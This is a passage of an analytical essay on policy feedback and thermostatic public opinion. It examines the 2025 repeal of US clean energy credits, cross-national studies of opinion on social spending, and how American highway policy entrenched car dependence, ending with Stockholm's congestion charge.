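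The benefits were also too recent to have produced many defenders. Most of the factory workers had not yet been hired, and some would have to move to the area, while people who disliked the plants already lived there. In Marshall Township, Michigan, challengers who campaigned against local support for the plant won three seats on the township board in 2024. The drawbacks came before the benefits, as they had for older people under the Medicare expansion of 1988. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing the law earlier would have helped, because both states had courted carmakers for decades and Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law passed. This is a good argument about these two plants, but it applies less to projects that companies started because of the credits.

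Low traceability explains why few voters pressed their representatives, but it cannot explain why representatives who had praised the credits in writing voted to cut them.

### Local investment and votes

Studies of the 2024 election mostly agree that the investments did not help Democrats. Bergquist and Shepherd found no increase in support for Kamala Harris in counties with new clean energy factories. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compares counties that received investment with similar ones that did not. It finds no consistent reward or punishment in presidential, congressional or gubernatorial races.

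Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, also found no general effect, but he found a shift of 2 to 3 points toward the Democrats in counties exposed to both import competition and pressure to reduce emissions. He had expected this, reasoning that a new factory matters more where older ones are closing. That explanation is plausible, but an effect found in only one group of counties needs to be confirmed in another election.

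Opinion about renewable energy may have changed more than votes. Balkir compared areas that qualified for larger credits with other fossil-fuel-dependent areas that did not, mainly because their unemployment was lower. After the law passed, support for requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable energy rose by 5 points more in the areas with larger credits. Among Republicans the increase was 10.5 points, from a base of about 50 percent. Support for other environmental rules did not change significantly, so this was probably not a general move toward environmentalism. In the thermostat model's terms, investment may have raised the level of renewable energy people wanted.

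Balkir's result is compatible with the survey by Gazmararian and colleagues, because people can come to like wind farms without knowing that a federal credit helped pay for them. The result also makes a thermostatic explanation of the repeal less likely. If the public had been reacting against too much clean energy, we would expect support to fall where the most was built. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* adds that the law provoked nothing like the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that mobilized against the Affordable Care Act.

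### Party loyalty, cost and principle

A CSIS study of an earlier vote helps show when local interests can overcome party loyalty. In 2023 the House voted on whether to overturn Biden's suspension of new tariffs on some imported solar panels. Twelve Democrats voted for the tariffs and eight Republicans voted against them. Each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to support the tariffs, while the number of solar developers, who benefit from cheap imports, had no significant effect. The size of the factory effect is uncertain because so few members broke with their party, but the Democrats who did said they were protecting local manufacturers.

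That vote concerned a single issue, which divided the solar industry but did not set it against fossil fuels. By contrast, the 2025 bill contained most of Trump's domestic program, and a no vote would have put all of it at risk. Don Bacon of Nebraska, who had signed the March letter, told The New Republic that he had to weigh the whole bill and wanted its income tax rates made permanent (*The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy*, 2025). Nordhaus argues that Republicans in competitive districts cared more about Medicaid and the deduction for state and local taxes. Trump also threatened dissenters. When Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected to the bill's Medicaid and energy provisions, Trump attacked him publicly, and Tillis announced that he would not run again.

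The Senate voted separately on one credit, for home efficiency. Sen. Shaheen's *Summary of Select Energy Provisions in the Senate-Passed Budget Reconciliation Bill* records that her amendment to keep it failed 49 to 51. Democrats held only 47 seats, so at least two Republicans must have supported it. Combining everything in one bill therefore seems to have hidden some Republican support for the credits, but separate votes might not have saved them.

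The cost of the credits gave Republicans a reason to end them. The Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand One Year After* (2026) reports that Congress's estimators first expected the credits to cost about $80 billion over five years, then quadrupled that figure as more companies and households used them. Heavy use should create more defenders, but it also increased the savings from ending the credits, and Republicans needed savings to offset their tax cuts.

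Some opponents objected on principle. Thirty-eight House Republicans signed a letter calling for full repeal, and ten of them had projects linked to the law in their districts. One of the ten, Ralph Norman of South Carolina, said that taxpayers should not have to prop up any one industry, though his district had six projects promising 1,933 jobs. Nordhaus similarly opposes permanent subsidies for wind and solar, which he considers mature technologies, and argues that they add to the cost of keeping a grid reliable. These objections are serious even where the law brings jobs. But they do not explain the final bill, which extended subsidies for corn ethanol, a technology at least as mature.

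Party loyalty probably mattered most. It accounts for the difference between the letters and the votes, and Congress's choice of which credits to cut fits Republican hostility to wind, solar and electric cars. Cost helps explain why the largest of those credits were so vulnerable.

### Projects and politics since the repeal

The administration soon tightened the rules further. Three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to "strictly enforce" the end of the wind and solar credits, as Gibson Dunn's *Focus on Clean Energy Tax Provisions in the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) explains. In August 2025 the Treasury began requiring most developers to start physical work on a project before the deadline to qualify, instead of letting them qualify by spending 5 percent of its cost.

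Companies canceled $57 billion of planned clean energy investment in 2025, equal to 41 percent of the amount they announced that year, up from $11 billion, or 5 percent, in 2023. The Roosevelt Institute found that 64 percent of the investment canceled since July 2025 was in projects whose subsidies Congress had reduced or ended. Those cuts cannot be the only cause, since the rest was in projects that kept their subsidies. In December 2025 Ford announced that both battery plants would move away from electric vehicles and that many workers in Kentucky would lose their jobs, which almost nobody there had expected.

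About half of the new investment announced since the law passed is going ahead without the full credits. Wind and solar projects that met the construction deadline can still receive credits, in some cases through 2030. Partly for this reason, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, projects the same additions of clean power capacity through 2030 in its low, middle and high emissions scenarios. Congress largely spared existing recipients, as Thatcher's government did when it cut SERPS, so the companies best able to fight the law had less reason to do so.

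Democrats tried to make the repeal an issue in the 2026 midterms. Their early list of target districts included many of the 13 House Republicans who had voted for the first version of the bill and then asked the Senate to soften it, according to Axios' *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law* (2025). Democrats planned to talk about utility bills and lost jobs more than the climate. But health care and gasoline costs were voters' top concerns in KFF's polling before the election, and there is no clear evidence so far that the credits changed votes. Any effect will be hard to isolate, because electricity prices depend on much besides the credits, and the same Republicans had also voted to cut Medicaid.

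## Statistical tests of whether established programs weaken the thermostat

The clean energy credits are one case, so they cannot show whether programs usually raise the amount of policy people want. Statistical studies test for a general pattern across many years, countries or policy areas. If established programs build support, people should react less against higher spending on them than the thermostat model predicts. Researchers have found weak reactions in several areas, including pensions. But inattention may explain these reactions, as it may explain Wlezien's 1995 results on social spending.

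### Why a weak response is ambiguous

A small model makes the problem clear. It is only an illustration, not a model that researchers have fitted to data. Suppose policy starts at P0, which is exactly what people want, and then rises to P. People notice a share s of the increase. The level they want also rises, by a share e of the increase, because they come to depend on the program or to see it as normal. Their relative preference, R, is the level they want minus the level they think they have:

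R = [P0 + e(P − P0)] − [P0 + s(P − P0)] = (e − s)(P − P0)

If spending rises from 100 to 110, the model gives these results:

| What people notice and want | s | e | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| They notice the whole increase and want the same level as before | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| They notice the whole increase and come to want 6 more than before | 1 | 0.6 | −4 |
| They notice only 4 of the 10 and want the same level as before | 0.4 | 0 | −4 |
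| They notice only 4 of the 10 and come to want 6 more than before | 0.4 | 0.6 | +2 |

A poll that asks whether the government spends too much or too little would get the same answer, −4, from a public that has grown attached to the program and from one that hasn't been paying attention. The political difference is that an opponent could turn the inattentive public against the program by publicizing its true cost, which the attached public already knows. When e is larger than s, people want still more after the increase.

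Regressing R on spending gives an estimate of the difference e − s. More years of data make that estimate more precise but don't let us estimate e and s separately.

A third explanation is that governments also respond to opinion. Suppose the population ages, people want spending to rise from 100 to 110, and the government raises it to 110. R stays at zero throughout. A researcher who overlooked the aging would see spending rise without any public reaction, and might conclude that the program had created its own support.

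### American social spending since 1976

The choice of a stand-in for the level of spending people want can reverse a result. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, compared the General Social Survey's questions about education, the environment, health and welfare with the money Congress approved from 1976 to 2019. They used GDP as the stand-in because Americans tend to want more social spending when the economy grows. With GDP in the model, each additional $100 billion of social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support for more spending by about 2.4 points. In a similar model without GDP, it raised net support by about 0.3 points. A researcher who ran only the second model might conclude that social spending increases demand for more.

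The two versions give different results because GDP and social spending grew together, with a correlation of 0.95. Van Hauwaert and colleagues have good theoretical reasons to include GDP, and the thermostatic response they find is probably real. But their method would have trouble detecting slow changes in what people expect from government. If decades of rising benefits led Americans to expect more, their expectations would have risen nearly in parallel with GDP, and the model would attribute much of the change to the economy.

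The same problem affects the 2004 working paper by Soroka and Wlezien, which used a yearly trend to capture any steady rise in the level of spending people want. In Britain, net support for more spending on health and on education would have grown by about 4 points a year if spending and the economy had not changed. They attribute such trends to growing wealth. People getting used to better services would produce the same trend, so the trends in these models may already include self-reinforcing feedback.

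Van Hauwaert and colleagues also tested whether people respond to the budget for the area they are asked about or to social spending as a whole. Taking the four areas together, only total spending had a statistically reliable effect. Americans also seem to infer policy from the president's party. With spending held constant, net support was about 3 points lower under a Democrat. Both results suggest people don't follow individual budgets closely.

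### The health service and American welfare

If age or universal coverage weakened the thermostat, the public should respond less to spending changes in old programs that serve everyone. Soroka and Wlezien's estimates for the United States, Britain and Canada allow a rough check, but the raw numbers can't be compared directly across programs. An extra $1 billion lowered Americans' net support for environmental spending by 1.67 points and for health spending by only 0.14 points. These figures don't show how much more sensitive people were to environmental spending, because a billion dollars was a much smaller change for the health budget, which was much larger and changed by more dollars from year to year.

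A more useful question is whether people responded to a particular program at all. For each country, Soroka and Wlezien split spending in each area into a part that moved with other social spending and a part specific to that area. The table shows how net support changed with each extra billion of area-specific spending, in 1996 dollars or 1987 pounds.

| Area | Change in net support | Standard error |
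|---|---|---|
| US welfare | −0.70 | 0.25 |
| US health | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| US education | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| British health | −3.83 | 1.72 |
| British education | −4.17 | 1.58 |
| British roads | −0.91 | 4.70 |

The National Health Service was about thirty years old when the British data began in 1978, and it covered everyone. It was also one of the programs Thatcher found hardest to cut. Yet the British public reacted clearly to health spending, asking for less of an increase when spending rose. This is evidence against the idea that age and universal coverage switch off the thermostat, but it is limited because Soroka and Wlezien had only 18 annual observations and filled in several missing ones from nearby years.

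The result also shows that a program can be entrenched even when the thermostat works. The British wanted more health spending throughout the period, so a rise in spending reduced their demand for more without making them want cuts.

Soroka and Wlezien explain the differences between countries mainly by federalism. When several governments share responsibility for a service, people find it harder to tell how much is spent on it. As they had predicted, the public's response to spending was strongest in Britain, weaker in the United States and weakest in Canada, where people reacted mostly to social spending as a whole. In the small model's terms, Canadians had a lower s. Someone who ignored federalism could easily mistake this weaker response for a sign that Canadian programs were better entrenched.

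But federalism can't be the full explanation. National governments pay for defense in both the United States and Britain, yet a 1 percent increase in defense spending lowered net support by about 0.6 points in the United States and almost 4 points in Britain. Some of this gap arises because the American model counts only the first year's response.

Neither study covers Social Security. Soroka and Wlezien did not include it among their policy areas, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues excluded general retirement and disability insurance from their measure of welfare spending.

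### Twenty-one countries compared

Busemeyer and colleagues included pensions in a comparison of 21 wealthy democracies. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked whether the government should spend more or less in several areas, with a reminder that "much more" might require a tax increase.

The two surveys interviewed different people, so the researchers could not follow individuals. Instead, they built a pseudo-panel, which follows types of people. They divided each country's respondents by three age groups, three levels of education and three social classes, making 27 types. They could then compare, for instance, young, working-class Norwegians with little schooling in 1996 and in 2006. They averaged each group's answers on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more") and related the averages to government spending one to five years earlier. Averaging removes much of the random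 variation between individuals, but the young people of 2006 were a new generation, so a pseudo-panel can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

Busemeyer and colleagues classify feedback by its direction, scope and timing. Feedback is "accelerating" if a policy makes people want it expanded further, "self-reinforcing" if they want to keep it as it is, and "self-undermining" if they turn against it. It is specific when, for example, pension spending affects opinion about pensions, and general when total social spending does. It can be a quick reaction to a recent change or the slow result of choices made long ago.

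In the small model, feedback is accelerating when e is greater than s, self-reinforcing in their narrow sense when e equals s, and self-undermining when e is less than s. Their label "self-undermining" therefore covers an ordinary thermostatic response as well as a real loss of support. Researchers can't distinguish between the two using only survey questions about "more" or "less".

The table gives their estimates for spending averaged over the previous five years, with all control variables included and standard errors in parentheses. A negative number means people asked for less additional spending where the government already spent more.

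| Opinion about spending on | Effect of spending in that area | Effect of total social spending |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | −0.083 (0.042) | −0.046 (0.048) |
| Health | −0.058 (0.036) | −0.026 (0.042) |
| Pensions | 0.012 (0.043) | −0.116 (0.040) |
| Education | −0.027 (0.047) | 0.124 (0.058) |

Unemployment benefits showed the most consistent thermostatic response. The estimates were negative at every time lag, and higher spending was also associated with a larger share of people who wanted cuts. The response to health spending was weaker and depended on the control variables. Pension spending had no detectable effect on demand for more pension spending.

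This fits the idea that beneficiaries protect pensions but not unemployment benefits, as Thatcher's experience also suggested. Busemeyer and colleagues mention public satisfaction with existing pensions as one possible explanation. But an aging population raises pension spending and gives more people a reason to want it, which would hide a thermostatic response even if pensions had created no support of their own. The evidence that the two programs differ is also weaker than it looks in the table. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11 percent of the time.

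The pension result also depends on how spending is measured. People in countries with high total social spending were less likely to want more spent on pensions. They may have been reacting to the overall size of the welfare state, or to the taxes that pay for it. Pensions may therefore be less protected from the thermostat than the first column implies.

Education is the only area with an accelerating effect, and it comes from total social spending, not education spending. The effect is therefore hard to attribute to schools building their own constituency. People in generous welfare states may simply want the next increase to go to education. The effect also lost statistical significance when Busemeyer and colleagues dropped groups of fewer than twenty respondents.

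They suggest that a policy area's maturity may explain part of the pattern. They think accelerating feedback is more likely in young areas with room to grow, such as early childhood education, while pensions and unemployment insurance more often produce satisfaction or opposition. This conjecture suggests that demand for expansion fades as a program approaches the size people want, which the thermostat model would also predict. It doesn't predict that the thermostat weakens with age.

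None of these studies tests the effect of a program's age directly, because Busemeyer and colleagues, Soroka and Wlezien, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues all left age out of their models. Age is also hard to separate from policy area in these comparisons. Pensions are old, but they also go to a large group that people expect to join, and either feature might explain a weak response.

Two further limits make the study a poor test of slow feedback. It mostly compares countries, so its estimates also reflect other differences between countries such as Denmark and the United States. It also looks back at most five years, because the researchers thought the link between older policies and present opinion was too tenuous to measure this way. Social Security took about fifteen years to become secure, so a five-year window would have missed much of that process.

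### Attitudes toward pension reform

Pension reformers face choices that a general question about spending does not capture. Fernández and Jaime-Castillo (2013), in *Positive or Negative Policy Feedbacks?*, examined what people in 27 European countries thought of cutting benefits, raising contributions or raising the retirement age. They conclude that the results mainly support negative feedback, but the pattern differed among the three options.

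People were less willing to raise contributions where contributions were already high, as the thermostat model predicts. They were also less willing to cut benefits where more old people were poor. That could be a thermostatic response to inadequate pensions, but poverty in old age also depends on wages, savings and family support.

The retirement age showed the opposite pattern, with people more willing to raise it where it was already high. They may have grown used to working longer, which would be self-reinforcing feedback. But it may also have been easier to raise the retirement age in countries where people minded less to begin with, and a comparison between countries can't show whether the attitudes or the higher retirement age came first.

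A pension program may therefore lead people to resist its costs while accepting its rules. Opinion about total pension spending could stay flat while both attitudes changed.

### When opinion and policy cause each other

In a 2017 study, Breznau tried to address whether public opinion or policy comes first by modeling the effect of each on the other. He combined international opinion surveys with data on social spending and on how far benefits let people live without a wage. He argues that earlier tests usually allowed for an effect in only one direction, although the theories behind them involve effects in both.

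Opinion and policy can reinforce each other without growing forever. Suppose that each extra unit of public support raises policy by 0.5 units, and each extra unit of policy raises support by 0.4 units. If an outside event raises support by 1 unit, policy rises by 0.5, which raises support by another 0.2. The next round adds 0.04 to support, and later rounds add less and less. Support settles 1.25 units above where it started. If each extra unit of policy instead lowered support by 0.4 units, as in a thermostatic response, the increase would settle at about 0.83 units.

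Breznau concludes that self-reinforcement and a stable balance can coexist. He proposes the term "positive returns" for a process that can strengthen retrenchment as well as expansion. For example, people who have lived through cuts might come to expect less, which would help keep the cuts in place. Thatcher's sale of council houses worked a little like this, although the buyers also had property to defend.

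Modeling both directions is an improvement, but it requires strong assumptions. To estimate the effect of policy on opinion, researchers need something that changes policy without affecting opinion in any other way. The Oregon studies similarly had to assume that the lottery affected voting only through insurance. To estimate the effect of opinion on policy, researchers need something that changes opinion but has no separate effect on policy. They rarely find either in national statistics. A country's wealth, for instance, affects both what people want and what the government can afford.

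### Attention and time

Politicians follow budgets more closely than most citizens do, so studying them reduces the problem of inattention. *Negative feedback, political attention, and public policy* (Baekgaard, Larsen and Mortensen 2019) used about 3,000 survey responses from local politicians in more than 90 Danish municipalities, covering seven issues over three years. The politicians generally wanted less additional spending where past spending had been higher. This response was strongest on issues that received little political attention and disappeared on issues that received a lot.

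This is the opposite of what we would expect if attention's only effect were to inform people about policy, because a higher s strengthens the thermostatic response in the small model. One likely explanation is that the politicians already knew roughly what their municipality spent, so they learned little about the budget from the attention but faced new demands. For example, a scandal in a nursing home might make them want more spending there whatever the current level.

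Baekgaard and colleagues therefore provide evidence that attention can change what policymakers want. They do not show that beneficiaries caused the change, since an issue may also reach the agenda because its opponents are angry. Unlike citizens answering a survey, local politicians also have to balance a budget, so they may ask for less after a year of high spending because money is short.

Another way to separate the two forces is to follow opinion for long enough after a decision. *Backlash and Legitimation* (Ura 2014) did this for US Supreme Court decisions. It used a measure of how liberal or conservative Americans' overall policy preferences were, and adjusted for the actions of Congress and the state of the economy. After liberal decisions, opinion at first became more conservative, as the thermostat model predicts, but in the long run this backlash faded and opinion moved toward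 the Court's position.

A program could produce the same sequence if people noticed an expansion at once but took years to depend on it. In the small model, s would be high from the start and e would slowly rise above it. However, Ura attributes the long-run change to the Court's unusual authority, and contrasts the Court with Congress and the president, whose actions produce mainly thermostatic cycles. A pension lacks that authority, so his result doesn't establish that social programs follow the same path, but it does show that a study of only the first year or two can get the long-run direction wrong.

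### How to measure attachment and attention separately

The simplest way to distinguish attachment from inattention is to tell some people what the government spends. Take the increase from 100 to 110 again, and suppose a survey finds an R of −4. The researchers then tell a random half of the respondents the actual level of spending. If the uninformed half answered −4 because they had missed most of the increase, the informed half should answer −10. If the program has raised the level people want, the informed half should stay at −4. This would be cheap, but the figure might influence what people say they want, so the survey should ask for their preferred level first.

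That question is easier to answer about a payment than about a national budget. Suppose a monthly child payment rises from $200 to $300, and people wanted $200 beforehand. A year later, they believe on average that the payment is $260 and say it should be $240. They have noticed 60 percent of the increase, and the amount they want has risen by 40 percent of it. They would still say the government pays $20 a month too much, even though the program has raised the amount they want.

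In a full test, researchers would interview the same people before the expansion and for at least ten years afterward. They would ask each time what people think the program pays, what it should pay, how much of their income comes from it, and whether they have made plans that depend on it. If dependence raises the amount people want, that amount should rise most among those who come to rely on the payment. The government would also need to introduce the expansion at random, or in different places at different times for reasons unrelated to local demand. Otherwise, the places that already wanted more might get it first.

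Few studies combine these measurements. Larsen reviewed only studies that analyzed individuals, which left out Soroka and Wlezien's work on national opinion and Breznau's model of the loop. Researchers have also seldom asked whether social policy reforms change the importance people attach to an issue, as Fernández, Wiß and Anderson (2024) note in *Issue salience and feedback effects*.

Testing the effect of age would take longer still. Comparing old programs with new ones would exaggerate the effect, because many unpopular programs are repealed before they become old. Congress repealed the 1988 Medicare expansion after 17 months, for example, so it would be missing from the older group. Researchers would have to follow a group of programs from their creation, keep the repealed ones in the results, and measure how people respond to expansions of the same program as it ages.

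## Highways and dependence on the car

One of the strongest ways a policy lasts is by changing where people live and how they get to work, an effect that surveys about spending can't measure. American highway policy changed both on a huge scale. In YouGov's *Transportation* (2026), 52 percent of American adults said it was difficult to walk to the places they need to go. People who can't get to work without a car have good reason to defend the roads, even if they hate driving.

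### How a technology gets ahead

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. More drivers attract more filling stations and mechanics, and more streetcar riders justify more frequent service. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall guessed in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm got a good start, but economists could not say which firm that would be. In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur treated the outcome as partly a matter of chance.

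Suppose that people arrive in a new city one at a time, and each must choose between a car and the streetcar. Half are natural riders, who start out valuing the streetcar at 50 points and a car at 40. The other half are natural drivers, with the opposite values. Every earlier user of a technology adds one point to its value for everyone. At first people choose what they like, so the two numbers stay close and depend on who happens to arrive. The table shows what a natural rider does if cars pull ahead:

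| Drivers so far | Streetcar riders so far | Value of a car to a natural rider | Value of the streetcar | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 70 | Streetcar |
| 30 | 21 | 70 | 71 | Streetcar |
| 32 | 21 | 72 | 71 | Car |
| 132 | 21 | 172 | 71 | Car |

Once cars have 11 more users than the streetcar, every newcomer buys a car, including those who would have preferred the streetcar. One technology gets that far ahead after about 120 arrivals on average, and each is equally likely to win. When cars lead by 11, a subsidy of slightly over one point would bring people who naturally prefer the streetcar back to it, but after another hundred people choose cars, the subsidy would have to exceed 101 points.

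This is lock-in, a concept Pierson borrowed from economics to describe public programs. Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, shows that small accidents do not always average out and can decide which technology wins. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that the winner may be the less efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it. Expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people who think cars will win have a reason to buy one now.

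The model fits the history of the car only in part. Cars came to dominate travel in nearly every rich country, which would be unlikely if chance had decided the outcome in each. They probably had real advantages almost everywhere, and history had more influence on how much each country came to depend on them. The model also leaves out government. Each new car makes other cars much more valuable to their owners only if somebody builds roads, pays for them and gives cars the right to use the street. In the United States, organized groups fought over all three.

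### The contest over city streets

Before the car, people walked, sold goods and let their children play in city streets. The historian Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes how many of them saw early motorists as dangerous intruders. Cars killed around 200,000 Americans during the 1920s, and many of the dead in cities were children and other pedestrians. In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and automobile clubs campaigned hard against the measure, and voters rejected it that November.

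The industry organized in response to the scare. Its trade association offered newspapers free accident reports that tended to blame pedestrians. Automobile clubs promoted the word "jaywalker," from "jay," an insult for a country bumpkin, and paid for school lessons that taught children to stay out of the road. In 1925, Los Angeles restricted where people could cross the street, and a model ordinance backed by the US Commerce Department helped spread similar rules from 1928.

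Norton shows that people disputed how streets should be used and that the industry worked to settle the dispute. It is less clear that the industry overrode what most people wanted. Cincinnati's voters had a free choice, and the number of cars registered in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1930, so a growing share of the public drove or hoped to. But the order of events matters for policy feedback because motorists and their suppliers, unlike pensioners, had organized before the federal government created its largest program for them.

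### The highway lobby and the Trust Fund

Oregon passed the first state gasoline tax in 1919, and within about ten years every state had one. During the Depression, states began to spend the revenue on schools and relief. The National Highway Users Conference, founded in 1932 under Alfred Sloan of General Motors, campaigned to reserve gasoline taxes for roads. Its members and allies included carmakers, oil and tire companies, truckers, automobile clubs and farm organizations. Road contractors had their own association, and so did the state highway officials who gave them work. In 1934 Congress agreed to reduce federal highway aid to states that spent fuel taxes on other things, and many states later wrote into their constitutions that the taxes must be spent on roads.

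In 1955 the House of Representatives rejected a national highway bill by 292 votes to 123, after truckers and the oil and tire industries, which all wanted roads, objected to the taxes that would pay for them. Congress tried again the next year with milder taxes and a promise to spend the money on highways. The Bureau of Public Roads had meanwhile sent members maps showing where the new roads would run through their cities. The House passed the new bill by 388 to 19.

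The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorized $25 billion over 13 years for a 41,000-mile system of Interstate highways. The federal government would pay 90 percent of the cost, so a state that refused a $10 million road would save only $1 million. An accompanying tax law raised the federal gasoline tax from 2 to 3 cents a gallon and created the Highway Trust Fund to hold the proceeds, which had previously gone into general revenue. Roosevelt had used the payroll tax to give workers a claim to their pensions, and the Trust Fund gave road users a similar claim to the fuel tax.

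The fund's revenue grew as Americans drove more. They drove about 630 billion miles in 1956 and 1.1 trillion in 1970. A typical car of the period went about 14 miles on a gallon, so someone who drove 10,000 miles a year bought about 714 gallons. At 4 cents a gallon, the rate from 1959, that person paid roughly $29 a year into the fund. A new highway that led a million families to buy a car and move to the suburbs would bring in another $29 million a year for more highways. Congress would not have to raise the tax to get that money, and those families would now need the roads.

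Rising incomes and the baby boom would have increased driving even without a highway fund. The earmark automatically turned that increase into road spending, so roads never had to compete with schools, housing and public transit for the money.

### Homes, industries and habits

In *The political economy of car dependence*, Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues (2020) identify five parts of the system that keeps people driving: the car industry, the provision of roads, urban sprawl, the provision of public transport, and the culture around cars. They argue that the links between these parts matter most. For instance, sprawl makes buses expensive to run, and poor bus service leads people in sprawling suburbs to buy cars. The five parts create physical, economic and cultural dependence, which differ in how hard they are to reverse.

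Physical dependence comes from homes and jobs in places that only a car can reach. In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (2007), the economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated that each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18 percent. Officials may have built more roads in cities whose residents were already leaving, so he relied on variation in highways that came from a 1947 federal plan, which planners had drawn mainly to connect distant cities for trade and defense, with little regard to commuting. The total population of central cities fell by 17 percent between 1950 and 1990, and he calculated that without the Interstates it would have grown by about 8 percent.

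The move to the suburbs also changed politics. In *The Political Consequences of Spatial Policies* (2015), the political scientist Clayton Nall compared similar suburban counties with and without Interstates. The counties with highways became less Democratic, especially in the South, and metropolitan areas with more highways developed a wider political gap between city and suburb. Planners did not assign highways at random, so some of the difference may reflect changes that were already under way. If Nall is right, highways increased their own political support by gathering drivers into districts whose representatives had few transit riders to answer to, rather than by changing anyone's mind.

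Governments depend economically on the car industry for jobs, profits and tax revenue. When General Motors and Chrysler were about to collapse in 2008 and 2009, a Republican and then a Democratic president rescued them, and the government committed about $80 billion to the industry. Mattioli and colleagues call this kind of relationship the "capture" of the state, and say that the industry's defenders use contradictory economic arguments as it suits them. "Capture" may be too strong a word for the rescue, since a government could reasonably fear mass layoffs in any industry during a recession. But that fear is also a form of dependence, and it can exist without lobbying.

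Cultural dependence is the hardest to measure. In the YouGov survey, 80 percent of adults called driving enjoyable, and 35 percent said the same of riding a bus. About a quarter had no opinion of trains, presumably because they seldom ride one. People may enjoy driving because they grew up with it, or because driving on a well-funded road is more pleasant than waiting for an infrequent bus. The survey can't separate these reasons from a liking for cars that people would have anywhere.

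### The case that people simply prefer cars

Many critics of the lock-in account think people live in suburbs and drive because they prefer to. The historian Robert Bruegmann argued in *Sprawl* (2005) that cities have spread outward for centuries whenever people became richer and travel became cheaper, including in Europe and long before the Interstates. Suburban houses offer privacy and space, and a car lets people travel when they like. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 57 percent of Americans preferred a community of larger houses spaced farther apart, even with schools and shops several miles away, and 42 percent preferred smaller houses within walking distance of them.

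Baum-Snow's results partly support this view. The population of metropolitan areas grew by 72 percent over the same forty years, so even if central cities had grown by 8 percent, most of the additional people would have lived outside them. Highways sped up and enlarged a shift to the suburbs that would have happened anyway.

People can prefer the suburbs and still be locked in to driving. Zoning laws in most American suburbs forbid apartments and corner shops on most residential land, so people who want a walkable neighborhood compete for a limited supply and pay more for it. A family that would choose a suburb anyway may still have no practical way to give up its second car. The simplest reading is that most Americans wanted something like the suburbs and that policy then made the alternatives scarce. Driving alone doesn't show that someone supports the highway program or that the program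 left them no choice.

### Freeway revolts

The highway coalition began to lose in the cities when it was at its strongest. In January 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors canceled seven of the city's ten planned freeways. Residents of New Orleans, Baltimore, Washington and many other cities fought similar plans in the 1960s. Governor Francis Sargent of Massachusetts stopped most highway construction around Boston in 1970 and two years later abandoned the main unbuilt routes inside the city.

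The program had created these opponents, an example of self-undermining feedback. It imposed heavy losses on particular neighborhoods at a known time. Federal officials later estimated that Interstate construction displaced more than a million people. Rural roads inconvenienced some farmers, but urban roads destroyed homes so that suburban commuters could get downtown faster. The resulting opposition did not protect all neighborhoods equally. Highway departments had often routed the first urban roads through Black neighborhoods, such as Rondo in St. Paul and Overtown in Miami, and finished them before residents had any effective means of resisting. Later opponents could use new federal laws on parks, planning and the environment.

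In 1973 Congress let cities trade planned Interstate segments for transit money. Boston used the exchange to help build a subway line along the route of a canceled highway. Congress also opened some of the Trust Fund's urban road money to buses that year, and later to rail. In 1982 it raised the gasoline tax by 5 cents and reserved 1 cent of the increase for transit. Highway groups had resisted sharing the fund, but sharing it gave transit agencies a stake in it too, which probably made the fuel tax easier to defend.

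The revolts stopped planned roads but closed almost none that people were already using. In 1986, San Francisco voters rejected a proposal to remove the Embarcadero Freeway, and the city tore it down only after an earthquake damaged it in 1989.

### A fuel tax frozen since 1993

Congress last raised the federal gasoline tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon. Because the tax is not indexed to inflation, it has lost more than half its value through drift. Cars also go farther on a gallon, and drivers of electric cars pay no gasoline tax. Between 2008 and 2021 Congress moved about $275 billion into the Highway Trust Fund, almost all of it from general revenue, to keep the fund from running out of money.

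The American Trucking Associations and the US Chamber of Commerce, the organized part of the highway coalition, both asked for a higher fuel tax, and Congress ignored them. Ordinary drivers want good roads but dislike paying more for fuel, and they easily notice a tax increase because filling stations display the price on giant signs. The road program's supporters were therefore strong enough to get it money from elsewhere but not to preserve its own source of funds. Congress also froze the payroll tax in the 1940s while it kept Social Security, so an earmarked tax seems to be easier to neglect than the program it finances.

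### Stockholm's trial

A congestion charge makes drivers pay to enter a crowded area at busy times. It is a good test of how attached people are to free use of the road, because drivers lose something they already have before they see the benefits. Stockholm tried such a charge from January to July 2006 and then held a referendum.

The Green party had forced a congestion charge trial on Stockholm in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, although the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. Attitudes became more negative between the decision to hold the trial and its start (Eliasson 2014, *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*). Once the charge began, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and opinion became more favorable. In the last poll of the trial, 54 percent supported the experiment, and 52 percent voted for the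 charge in the referendum (Access Magazine 2016). Support rose above two-thirds in the years after the charge became permanent in 2007 (Eliasson 2014, *The Stockholm congestion charges*).

The thermostat model would have predicted a fall in support instead. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* notes that support did slip a little later, when Stockholm and Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, revised their charges. Those revisions included higher rates, so people may respond thermostatically to some extent to the size of the charge, even if they accept that one should exist.

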